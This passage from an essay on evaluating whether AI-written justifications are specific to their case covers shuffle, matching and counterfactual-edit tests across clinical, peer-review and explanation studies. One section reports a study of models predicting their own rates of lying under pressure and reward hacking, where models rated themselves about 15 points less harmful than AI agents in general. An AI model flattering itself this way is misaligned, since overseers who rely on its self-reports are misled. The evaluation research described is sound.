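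None of this settles whether the AI notes were more specific. The raters compared two notes on the same patient, so they had no particular reason to notice a paragraph that the scribe also wrote for every other patient. Detail can raise a thoroughness rating whether or not the plan depends on it. In the Gold Coast study, the rater also checked the notes against a transcript of the consultation, but clinicians there pointed out that some of what belongs in a note comes from the patient's record and isn't said aloud. If the haemorrhage was in the record but didn't come up in conversation, a note that left it out could still match the transcript.

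Palm and colleagues report high agreement for most items, but they measured it by comparing the raters' disagreement with what random scoring would produce. On this measure, two raters who gave every note a 4 would agree perfectly even if neither could tell a good note from a bad one.

Clinicians' comments on the notes are sometimes more informative than the scores. Some of the Gold Coast staff found that the scribe leaned towards particular diagnoses and their typical features, which is close to a complaint about generic text. Memon and colleagues treat this as a form of bias, yet the 18 AI notes had scored a perfect 5 for freedom from bias on the rating form. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 ratings of AI notes on simulated visits, averaging 36.2 out of 50, with no clinicians' notes for comparison.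 Neurologists gave the highest scores, including 4.0 out of 5 for synthesis, but one objected that the scribes would settle on multiple sclerosis when the visit had left several diagnoses open. Such a note looks more specific than a careful list of possibilities, but the evidence doesn't support the extra specificity.

### Rubrics that ask about specificity

Some researchers ask about specificity directly. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, had four models classify images, such as photographs of flowers and pets, and explain their choices. Another model scored the explanations on nine scales. The scale for specificity depends on the share of the features in an explanation that are "precise, concrete, and non-generic":

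| Score | Share of features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1–33% |
| 3 | 34–66% |
| 4 | 67–99% |
| 5 | 100% |

The judge can use this scale without knowing anything about the other classes, which makes it easy to apply but limits what it measures. "He is 72 and has high blood pressure" would score 5, although it is true of both men with atrial fibrillation and so can't be the reason only one of them should start treatment now.

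A separate scale, local discriminativeness, measures what share of the features distinguish the chosen class from the other candidates. Its scores correlated with correct classification at 0.30 to 0.35 in three of the four explanation formats and at 0.21 in the fourth, which required formal logic. Specificity scores correlated at only about 0.13 to 0.18. When the researchers raised the number of candidate classes from two to four, average discriminativeness fell from 3.86 to 3.40, while no other scale changed significantly. The drop makes sense because a feature is less likely to rule out every alternative when there are more of them.

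This suggests that an evaluator should ask which facts favour this decision over the alternatives, rather than how precise the details are. But the result comes from images, and a feature that separates one breed of dog from another may be the same in every photograph of that breed, so it may identify the class without distinguishing individual cases within it.

*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) uses a similar scale, scoring reviewers' comments from 1 to 5 on whether they relate to specific parts of the paper. This grounding score would identify "the experiments are limited" as generic, but perhaps not "the experiments in section 4 are limited", which a reviewer could write about almost any paper with experiments in its fourth section.

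### Counting cited evidence

Counting how often a text refers to the evidence is less subjective than scoring it with a rubric. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers, counts references to a paper's figures, tables, sections and equations, and finds an average of 2.26 in human reviews. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) applies this idea to equipment incidents and then checks what the count missed.

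The study used 260 simulated incidents in which a sensor reading, such as a tank's level, differed from the expected value. Possible causes were a change in the process itself, a faulty instrument, or corruption of the value on its way to the operator. Conventional software, which Klymenko calls the detectors, assigned a cause to each incident. A language model used that decision and its evidence to write a short explanation, which a program then checked against six rules. For example, the explanation had to name the detectors' cause, and every number in it had to appear in the facts supplied. Four models, one of them tested through two software frameworks, wrote 1,300 explanations, and 1,296 passed.

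The models differed much more in how often their explanations quoted a measurement from the evidence. The smallest model, llama3.2, did so in 14% of its accepted explanations, and the largest, qwen2.5:32b, in 65%. One of llama3.2's explanations was "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process", which would fit every incident that the detectors attributed to the process. In one case, the largest model wrote that a vessel's temperature had moved from its baseline by 4.23 times the sensor's normal noise, at a physically plausible rate.

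Klymenko also rated 50 of the accepted explanations by hand and judged 46 of them faithful to the detectors' decision and its evidence. All four unfaithful ones came from a single mid-sized model. None of the ten from llama3.2 made an unsupported claim, but eight were generic and only restated the definition of the cause. An operator who already knew what a process change was would have learned only the name of the cause from them.

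"Faithful" here means only that an explanation accurately reported the decision the detectors had made. The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the wrong cause. An explanation could therefore be faithful, generic and wrong. The eight-in-ten figure is rough, because the sample was small and Klymenko was the only rater.

Counting numbers can misjudge specificity. Two of the rated explanations gave 40 seconds as the time a sensor had been stuck, when it was actually the time between the first alarm and the detectors' decision. The program accepted the number because it was in the evidence. The count can also miss a specific explanation that has no number, such as "the reading froze while the tank was filling". A fixed template that pastes in the first lines of the evidence, like the one Klymenko used as a fallback, would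 probably score well without any reasoning.

The largest model was much better than the smallest at including measurements in its explanations, but hardly any better at identifying the cause of an incident. When Klymenko gave the models the same evidence without the detectors' verdict, the largest identified the true cause in 52.3% of incidents and the smallest in 51.5%, compared with 90% for the detectors.

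### Stock phrases and irrelevant details

Klymenko could recognise the restated definitions because the definitions and several explanations were available to compare. An operator who saw only one explanation might take a restated definition for a finding about this tank. Medicare's auditors have the same difficulty when they review a single claim. Clearer instructions don't help the reader, because the missing information is in the other outputs.

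Experience helps to some extent. A cardiologist has read the sentence about shared decision-making many times and can easily think of a patient who needs a different decision but for whom the sentence would be just as true. She is less likely to recognise a phrase that one model repeats, especially if she is new to that model. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues defined two further scales, one for whether features distinguish a class from all others in the dataset and one for whether an explanation stays the same across repeated runs. They scored neither, because both need information from outside a single trial.

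Irrelevant details cause a different error by making generic reasoning look specific. The padded version of the generic sentence mentions the second man's age, blood pressure and haemorrhage without using them. All three details are precise, so the sentence could get a 5 for specificity, and it would score two on a count of cited numbers.

A reader can often catch generic reasoning by crossing out the details of the case and checking whether the rest still makes the same argument. This is harder when the details are presented as reasons, as in "Because he is 72 and bled three weeks ago, the risks are finely balanced, so he and his doctor should decide together." To see that the details have little effect on the conclusion, the reader has to imagine the sentence written for a man who has never bled: "Because he is 72 and has never bled, the risks are finely balanced, so he and his doctor should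 decide together." An evaluator with access to the model can edit the case and run the model again instead of guessing what it would have written.

### How reliable are model judges?

Evaluators increasingly use language models as raters because people are slow and expensive. A model given only one output lacks the same information a person would lack, and it may also have its own biases.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists "concreteness" among the known biases of LLM judges, meaning a preference for answers with specific details, numbers and complex terms. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare two answers about an image. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of comparisons, and the judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers changed the data so that the more informative answer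 was wrong in half of comparisons, accuracy fell to only slightly above chance. The judges had apparently been relying on how informative an answer looked, so padding could also mislead them.

A judge that prefers detail can still accept vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that model evaluators favoured vague responses more than people did, and that the two groups differed most on length and vagueness. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked down filler while still rewarding answers that were longer because they were more complete.

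Model judges' ratings agree only moderately with people's. In the image study, the judge's specificity scores correlated at 0.61 with the average of two human raters across 192 explanations, and at about 0.55 with a second judge model's scores. The model that scored peer reviews for grounding had an agreement of 0.53 with people, on a scale where 0 is chance. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked models whether passages from human rights cases were sufficient to support the outcome. The models' agreement with a legal expert was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and they often disagreed with each other about the same document, though there were only 30 documents.

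Judges can also be unreliable when choosing the better of two justifications. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve judges and found that they kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped. An evaluator who compares pairs should therefore run each pair in both orders.

The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gave three judges explanations of why a system had denied a request. Each denial had more than one reason. Suppose an application fails because the applicant's income is too low and a document is missing. An explanation that mentions only the income is true, but an applicant who fixed only that would be refused again. The researchers call an explanation valid if changing exactly the facts it names would get the request approved.

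When the researchers asked the judges whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings hardly separated valid explanations from invalid ones. A randomly chosen valid explanation ranked above a randomly chosen invalid one only 56% to 62% of the time, where 50% is chance. That figure was 97% when the researchers asked one of the judges whether changing the named facts would change the outcome.

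An evaluator should therefore ask a judge what would happen if the stated facts were different, not whether the justification seems correct or specific. The researchers could check the answers exactly, and they caution that only such a check shows which judges are good enough for this question. Medical decisions usually can't be checked exactly, so an evaluator would first have to test the judge on cases where experts already agree on the decisive facts.

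## Can a justification be matched to its own case?

A reader can't tell from one justification how well it would fit other cases, but an evaluator with many cases can measure this with a shuffle test. The evaluator measures how well each justification matches its own case, then swaps the justifications between cases and measures the match again. Most of the match should disappear if the justifications are specific, while little should change if they are generic.

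### GPT-4's feedback on research papers

The clearest example comes from peer review. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 write feedback on 3,096 papers from 15 Nature-family journals and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference.

They then used GPT-4 to extract the criticisms from its own feedback and from the human reviews, and to pair those that made the same point. It rated the similarity of each pair from 5 to 10. The researchers kept only pairs rated 7 or more, because the lower ratings often disagreed with human judgment. From these pairs they calculated a hit rate:

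hit rate = GPT-4's criticisms that match one of the reviewer's ÷ all of GPT-4's criticisms

The average hit rate against a single reviewer was 30.85% for the Nature journals, slightly above the 28.58% between two human reviewers. For ICLR, the figures were 39.23% and 35.25%. The published version of the study, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reports similar patterns for papers in eLife.

GPT-4's feedback could often agree with human reviews without being specific to the paper, for example if both asked for more data every time. To test for this, Liang and colleagues compared the feedback on each paper with human reviews of a different paper. For Nature, the other paper came from the same journal and the same broad category, such as biological sciences. For ICLR, it could be any paper from the same year.

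| | Reviews of the same paper | Reviews of another paper | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature journals | 30.85% | 0.43% | 98.6% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% | 90.0% |

The relative drop is the share of the original overlap that disappears, which for Nature is (30.85 − 0.43) ÷ 30.85. The result rules out one explanation for GPT-4's agreement with reviewers, that both mostly made comments that fit any paper.

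### Stock requests

The overlap that remained after shuffling was nine times as high for ICLR as for Nature. One likely reason is that all ICLR papers are about machine learning, while shuffling within a Nature category such as physical sciences could pair a paper on astronomy with one on chemistry. Some of the drop for Nature may therefore reflect a change of subject.

Stock requests probably account for part of the 3.91%. In a sample of ICLR papers, GPT-4 asked for experiments on more datasets 2.19 times as often as human reviewers did, and that request suits many machine learning papers. Two ICLR papers can also share a real fault, especially since the sample included rejected papers. The matching program also made mistakes, and people who checked 882 pairs it had matched judged 197 (22%) to be different points. We can't tell how much each of these contributed. Liang and colleagues shuffled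 only GPT-4's feedback, so we also don't know whether human reviews of different ICLR papers overlap as much.

The test can also miss generic comments, because a generic comment raises the shuffled overlap only if a human reviewer of the other paper made it too. About 42% of GPT-4's criticisms of Nature papers, and 23% of its criticisms of ICLR papers, matched none made by the paper's own reviewers, so the test provides almost no evidence on whether they were specific. For example, GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research 7.27 times as often as people did. It could have told every author to discuss real-world implications without raising the shuffled overlap much, since few reviewers ask for this.

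This may be why another assessment was much less favourable. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a system of several cooperating models that reduced the rate of generic comments from 60% with GPT-4 to 29%. Both results could be right, since the rate of generic comments covers all comments, including those that no reviewer made.

Liang and colleagues also asked 308 researchers about GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. Of these, 14% found it more specific than many peer reviewers' feedback, 17.3% about as specific, and 32.9% less specific than many but more specific than some. The remaining 35.8% presumably found it less specific still. One researcher called its reasons "too vague and not domain specific". The participants were volunteers, so they may have been unusually interested in AI. Their answers are compatible with the shuffle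 test, because a comment can apply to only one paper and still be too vague for the paper's authors to act on.

### Newer peer reviews

Gusev (2026) made a similar comparison in *Twice-Told Critiques*, using real reviews submitted to conferences and journals, many of them apparently written with AI. The study measures overlap as the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR 2026, two reviews of the same paper overlapped by 12.0% on average, against 0.2% for reviews of different papers. For ICLR 2027, whose reviews became public in November 2026, the figures were 21.3% and 0.1%.

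The overlap between different papers is far below Liang's 3.91% at the same conference, perhaps because Gusev used a stricter matching rule. Two criticisms matched only if one fix would answer both, so requests for comparisons with two different methods counted as separate problems. When Gusev counted any two criticisms of the same element of a paper as a match, the same-paper overlap for 2026 rose from 12.0% to 33.6%. A looser rule would presumably raise the overlap between different papers too, and it is more likely to reveal a stock complaint about "too few comparisons". An evaluator should therefore report shuffled and unshuffled results under both kinds of rule.

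The similarity measure also matters. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), word overlap clearly distinguished pairs of reviews of the same paper from pairs about different papers, but BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, was similar for both.

The rise from 12.0% to 21.3% doesn't show that reviews became more generic. Reviewers who find the same fault in one paper are not being generic, and the overlap between different papers didn't rise. The overlap within papers was also nearly as high, at 20.6%, when Gusev counted only criticisms that named a concrete element of the paper, such as a table or a dataset. AI probably contributed to the rise. A detector flagged 62.7% of the 2027 reviews as written or edited by a language model, and two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones over the two years. *Stop Automating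 Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds that AI reviewers lack the range of perspectives that human reviewers bring.

Reviews could still become more generic. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that training models on AI-written reviews made their reviews more alike across papers as well as within them. However, the study measured similarity with embeddings, which it acknowledges may reflect style more than substance.

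An evaluator can shuffle decisions as well as reasons. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models review 50 ICLR papers and rate them:

| Reviewer | Average rating, accepted papers | Average rating, rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.18 | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 |

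Llama's ratings had a correlation of −0.01 with the human ratings, compared with 0.62 for GPT-5's. Exchanging Llama's ratings between papers would therefore not have made them agree any less with the human ones. A review by Llama might still pass a shuffle test on its text, because it could mention the right methods and datasets even though its rating was unrelated to the human ratings. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) found a similar pattern in the content of reviews. It mapped the concepts in each review as a graph. Human reviews contained 50% more concepts for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o's contained only 5.7% more.

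### Matching without a human reference

Most decisions don't come with several human justifications to compare against. An evaluator can instead show an expert or another model one justification and k similar cases, and ask which case the justification was written for. A judge who guesses will be right 1/k of the time, or 25% with four cases.

Suppose the judge identifies the right case for 70 of 100 justifications, with four cases to choose from each time. If the judge either recognises the source or guesses at random, we can estimate how many justifications were recognisable:

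share recognised = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k) = (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60

The estimate is 60% because guessing would account for the other ten correct answers. A score of 30 out of 100 would be weak evidence that justifications can be matched to their cases, since a judge who only guessed would get even 34 or more about 3% of the time.

The other cases have to be close matches. If the choices were a man with atrial fibrillation, a child with asthma, a woman with a broken wrist and a man with gout, then "anticoagulation should be weighed against bleeding risk through shared decision-making" would identify the right patient every time, since only one of them has a condition that calls for an anticoagulant. A harder set would consist of four 72-year-old men with atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure:

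| History | What the guidance suggests |
|---|---|
| no serious bleed, healthy valves | start an anticoagulant |
| brain haemorrhage three weeks ago, healthy valves | wait |
| brain haemorrhage three weeks ago, mechanical heart valve | resuming is already reasonable |
| brain haemorrhage six weeks ago, healthy valves | consider resuming |

The generic sentence fits all four cases, so the judge can only guess which one it was written for. The sentence "It is too soon after his haemorrhage, and he has no mechanical valve" fits only the case of the man who should wait.

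The cases must also differ in at least one decisive fact. If the four men differed only in whether their fibrillation was intermittent or permanent, a good justification would be the same for all of them, and the judge would score 25% even though nothing was wrong with the justifications.

The decision itself can also show which case a justification belongs to. "Start today" rules out the man who should wait, even if no reasons follow. To prevent this, the evaluator can hide the decision or include cases with the same decision but a different reason. For example, a 55-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and no other risk factors doesn't need an anticoagulant either, but the reason is his low stroke risk. A justification that only argued against the drug would fit both him and the man with the recent haemorrhage.

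A low score may also mean that the judge lacks the knowledge to connect the reasons with the case. To check this, the evaluator can mix in justifications that experts wrote for the same patients. If the judge can't match those either, the low score is weak evidence that the model's justifications are generic.

### Restated facts

A model can pass this test without giving any reasons, by repeating the facts of the case. If the generic sentence opened with "In this man with a haemorrhage three weeks ago and healthy heart valves", the judge would pick the right man every time, even though the advice would still suit all four. Liang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by extracting only criticisms, leaving out GPT-4's summaries of the papers.

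One remedy is to remove the restated facts before the judge sees the justification, so the judge would have to guess again. But removing every fact would also ruin a good justification. For example, "Wait, because he bled into his brain three weeks ago" would become "Wait, because of a fact about him".

It is better to remove only the facts that the argument doesn't use. An evaluator can do this by rewriting each justification as a list of links between a fact and a conclusion, and giving the judge only the list:

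| Justification | Links |
|---|---|
| "He bled into his brain three weeks ago and has no mechanical valve, so it is too soon to resume." | recent haemorrhage, no mechanical valve → too soon |
| "In this man with a haemorrhage three weeks ago and healthy heart valves, anticoagulation should be weighed against bleeding risk." | none |

If a model does the rewriting, the evaluator should check that it hasn't improved the argument. A model that can recall the guidance could easily add the missing link between the haemorrhage and the need to wait, and the judge would then be matching the second model's reasoning instead of the first's.

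*RORA* (2024), a paper on evaluating written rationales, used a related rule when people rated explanations of answers to questions. Raters first decided whether an explanation supported the answer. If it did, they rated how much information it added beyond the question and answer combined, so an explanation that only restated them got no credit. The same instruction would work for cases, with the facts of the case replacing the question.

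Even a list of the stated links between facts and conclusions can be misleading. The sentence "Because he bled three weeks ago, the risks are finely balanced" would give the judge a link to match, even if the model would have reached the same conclusion for a man who had never bled. A matching test can't reveal this, because it uses only the justifications the model has already written.

### A trial of feedback on vague reviews

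Generic comments are also a problem in human reviews, and Thakkar and colleagues tested whether a language model could help reviewers fix them. Before reviewing began for ICLR 2025, they randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews receive automated feedback. The system used five instances of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for vague comments, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks, and to suggest revisions. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

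Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The 26.6% excludes about 3,500 reviews that were assigned to receive feedback but didn't, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. If none of those were revised, the rate would still be 22.4%. Because the assignment was random, we can be fairly confident that the feedback caused the extra revisions.

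The evidence that the suggestions made reviews more specific is weaker. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But all 100 reviews came from reviewers who had taken up more than 60% of the suggestions they received. The revised versions were also about 80 words longer on average, which may have influenced the researchers. At another machine learning conference, Kim, Deng and colleagues (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026) randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy allowing limited use of language models. Reviews written under this policy were 5.5% to 7% longer than those written under a ban and were rated slightly higher for quality, though the extra length explained part of the difference in ratings.

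Thakkar and colleagues quote two revisions that show why a closer test would be useful. One reviewer had objected that a paper's theorems relied on a strong assumption. After the feedback, the reviewer named earlier work that had managed without it, which gave the authors something definite to answer. Another reviewer had complained that a paper on image classification didn't cover other visual tasks, and then pasted in the system's example question, which asked how "the visual memory approach" might be adapted to those tasks.

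A judge could use the method's name to match that question to its paper, but with a different name the question would suit most papers on image classification. A matching test on the original and revised comments, with method names hidden, would show how many revisions were of this kind.

### Models' descriptions of themselves

A model's description of itself can be generic too. A model's statement that it would not abandon a correct answer because a user objected may describe that model in particular, or it may fit any AI assistant. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such statements by turning them into predictions. They used nine sets of behavioural tests, on topics such as lying under pressure and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). In one set, each model predicted how often it would give up a correct answer when a user pushed back, with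 a separate prediction for each academic subject. The researchers then measured how often it did.

They ran the tests on twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, and compared the models' predictions with several baselines. The last two in the table never consult the model whose behaviour they predict:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
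|---|---|
| the model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| the model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| the model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking the model about itself, since chance could explain the difference between 0.24 and 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar also ran the equivalent of a shuffle test. When the models had seen the questions, their predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Swapping in other models' behaviour therefore removed only 7% of the correlation, whereas the swap in Liang's study removed at least 90% of the overlap. Correlations and hit rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference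 is large.

A generic self-description can be correct when the same thing is true of every model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in the models' results on knowledge questions was particular to one model, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing. In tests of whether AI agents follow a policy during a long task, the share was about 97%, so self-knowledge could have helped. The models' predictions there were weak, but this may partly be because they saw only the opening of each task and the rest was hard to foresee.

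The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was on harmful behaviour, where models given only a description of the situation predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate. Where developers can't measure a model's behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar suggest measuring a similar model or asking about AI agents in general. Asking about agents in general predicts behaviour about as well as asking the model about itself, with less bias in the model's favour.

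## Does the justification change when the case changes?

An evaluator can test whether a justification depends on a fact by changing only that fact and running the model again. Researchers call this change a counterfactual edit. Shuffle tests and matching tests can't show whether a justification depends on a particular fact.

### The edit test

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a decisive fact, and write down how the decision and the reasons should change if it were different.
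2. Change that fact alone.
3. Run the model again with the same instructions and settings.
4. Compare the two decisions, then compare the two sets of reasons.

In the case of the man who had a brain haemorrhage three weeks ago, the evaluator could delete the haemorrhage from the description. The decision should then change from "wait" to "start", and the main reason from the recent haemorrhage to his stroke score of 2.

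The second run needs a new conversation, because an earlier answer can influence a later one. Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested this on intensive care records in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. They kept the current evidence the same and raised the earlier risk estimate from 10% to 90%, which shifted the models' new estimates by 26.2 percentage points. The models also responded more strongly to signs of worsening breathing than to equally large signs of improvement. An evaluator should therefore edit in both directions, for example by deleting the second man's haemorrhage and adding one to the first man's history.

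Comparing the reasons is the hardest step, because a model can mention a changed fact without using it. In *Reading the Mask* (Sharma, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), software measured breast tumours on MRI scans and converted the measurements into standard descriptive terms. A language model then wrote a rationale from those terms. When the researchers changed one term, the rationale reflected that change and no other in 99.3% of tests. But the model only had to put the terms into sentences, and the researchers note that a fixed template would be just as accurate.

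The generic sentence about anticoagulation could pass a test like that, because its wording would change even though its argument stayed the same. "In this man with a recent haemorrhage, anticoagulation should be weighed against bleeding risk" would become "In this man with no history of bleeding, anticoagulation should be weighed against bleeding risk." The evaluator should reduce each justification to its links between facts and conclusions, as in a matching test, and count the reasons as changed only if those links differ. Whoever compares the links shouldn't know which fact the evaluator edited.

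### The noise floor and the irrelevant edit

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their reasons can differ between two runs of the same case. The evaluator reruns each unedited case to measure this variation, called the noise floor. As a second control, the evaluator edits an irrelevant fact, such as changing the second man's fibrillation from intermittent to permanent.

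The following numbers are invented. An evaluator runs 100 cases, then runs each one again in three ways:

| Second run | Cases in which the reasons changed | Response above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| after a decisive edit | 70 | 50 points |
| after an irrelevant edit | 25 | 5 points |
| with no edit | 20 | none |

Without the rerun, the evaluator would have credited all 70 changes to the decisive edits. The remaining 50 points are still a strong response. If we treat the runs as independent, each difference in the last column has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true response to irrelevant edits could be zero.

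Subtraction slightly understates how many cases responded to the decisive edit. Some of the 20 cases that would have varied anyway may also have responded, and the evaluator can't tell. If random variation is equally likely in cases that respond and cases that don't, the evaluator can correct for this in the same way as for guessing in a matching test:

share responding = (0.70 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 62.5%

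The irrelevant edit is necessary because models can react to any change in the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1% of the answers. Chance could explain the difference between the two rates, so the changes after the gender swap are not clear evidence of gender bias.

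Comparing an edited question only with reruns of the original does not show whether the edit had more effect than rewording would. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of edit on three treatment decisions with two models, giving 24 combinations. The edit had a larger effect than rerunning the unchanged question in 14 combinations, but in only two of those was its effect also larger than that of a paraphrase. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) also found that adding repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant evidence to a case changed between 8.3% and 31.7% of diagnoses, depending on the model and the kind of addition.

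The amount of text edited also matters. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of a question, one model changed its answer about whether the patient could manage at home in 6% of cases, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60%. An irrelevant edit should therefore alter about as much text as the decisive edit. Yang and colleagues also swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, an edit that was certain to matter. The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, so the method could detect a real effect. An evaluator of justifications could include a few equally obvious edits to check this.

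One rerun per case gives only a rough estimate of the noise, so it is better to run each version many times and compare how often each decision or reason appears. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses this approach to test which changes to a prompt alter a model's behaviour. It counts an edit as effective if it changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change is 15 points or less. If a model advised the second man to wait in 18 of 20 runs, and in only 3 of 20 without the haemorrhage, the shift would be 75 points. The thresholds are judgment calls, but the gap between them keeps ambiguous results out of both groups.

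A low noise floor makes the test more sensitive, but it isn't a sign of good reasoning. A model that always wrote the same generic sentence would have a noise floor of zero. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) gave six models clinical reasoning problems and collected ten answers to each. The answers' consistency averaged 0.87 out of 1, but only 25% were correct.

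### Four possible outcomes

After an edit, the decision may change or stay the same, and so may the reasons. The table shows what each combination could look like when the evaluator deletes the second man's haemorrhage:

| Decision | Reasons | Before the edit | After the edit | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changed | changed | "Wait, because he bled three weeks ago." | "Start, because his stroke score is 2 and he has never bled." | The justification depends on the haemorrhage, as it should. |
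| changed | unchanged | "Wait. Clot risk and bleeding risk must be balanced." | "Start. Clot risk and bleeding risk must be balanced." | The justification is generic, because it supports opposite decisions equally well. |
| unchanged | changed | "Wait, because he bled three weeks ago." | "Wait, because his high blood pressure makes bleeding likely." | The model has found a new reason for a decision that is no longer right. |
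| unchanged | unchanged | "Wait. Clot risk and bleeding risk must be balanced." | "Wait. Clot risk and bleeding risk must be balanced." | Neither the decision nor the justification depends on the haemorrhage. |

The decision in the second row correctly changed from "wait" to "start", so an evaluator would have to read the reasons to notice that the justification is generic. Reading only the reasons isn't enough either, because each justification in the third row is specific when read alone, and the evaluator would miss the error.

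The right outcome depends on the edit. If the evaluator had instead changed the pattern of the man's fibrillation, neither his treatment nor the reasons for it should have changed. A single pair of runs can fall in any row by chance, so the evaluator should count all four outcomes across many cases and compare the totals with those from the reruns and the irrelevant edits.

A changed decision can also be wrong. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) edits the written reasoning of models that interpret medical images and checks whether the answer changes to the one the edited reasoning implies, which is a stricter test than checking whether it changes at all. A test that edits the case can apply the same standard by comparing the new decision with the one expected from the first step. Even the first row shows only that the decision and the stated reasons both respond to the fact, not that the stated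 reasons caused the decision.

### Changing a patient's history

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep a familiar diagnosis after the evidence for it has changed. In one case, a 22-year-old man has sudden stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. In the original version, he has previously had a spontaneous pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the edited version, he has instead had a clot in a deep vein. Such a clot can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Both versions mention a relative who had a collapsed lung, which could mislead a model in the edited version.

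The benchmark has 5,383 such pairs, covering 49 diseases. To build it, Chen and colleagues selected cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable. They used a language model to replace the features that pointed to the first diagnosis with features of the second, and kept a pair only if at least two of three judge models classified the edited case as now pointing to the second diagnosis.

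Their main measure, the bias trap rate, covers only the pairs in which the model diagnosed the original case correctly:

bias trap rate = edited cases that get the old diagnosis ÷ original cases diagnosed correctly

| Model | Original case correct | Both cases correct | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
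| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |

When GPT-5 had diagnosed the original case correctly, it repeated that diagnosis for the edited case 52% of the time and gave the correct new one 29% of the time (15.8 ÷ 54.3). In the remaining 19%, it must have switched to another wrong diagnosis. Counting every changed diagnosis as a success would give GPT-5 a score of 48%, though only 29% were right.

Random variation is unlikely to explain the high trap rates, because it would make models change their diagnosis more often. But the cases were difficult by design, and the models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer models or ordinary patients. Some of the edited cases may also have had more than one reasonable answer. For example, a doctor who saw the 22-year-old would probably want a scan before ruling out a collapsed lung, whatever the patient's history.

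These figures measure only decisions. Chen and colleagues also examined the reasoning behind three models' errors, using GPT-5 to classify it and people to check a sample. In more than 35% of GPT-5's own errors, its reasoning left out the changed evidence. In the rest, it included the evidence but analysed it too little or, about half as often, explained it away to fit the old diagnosis. Leaving the evidence out belongs in the last row of the four-outcome table, since the model gave the old diagnosis without using the new fact. Explaining it away belongs in the third row, because the reasons changed to keep the old diagnosis in place. The analysis covered only errors, so we don't know whether the reasons changed appropriately in the pairs that models got right.

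### Changing the medical evidence

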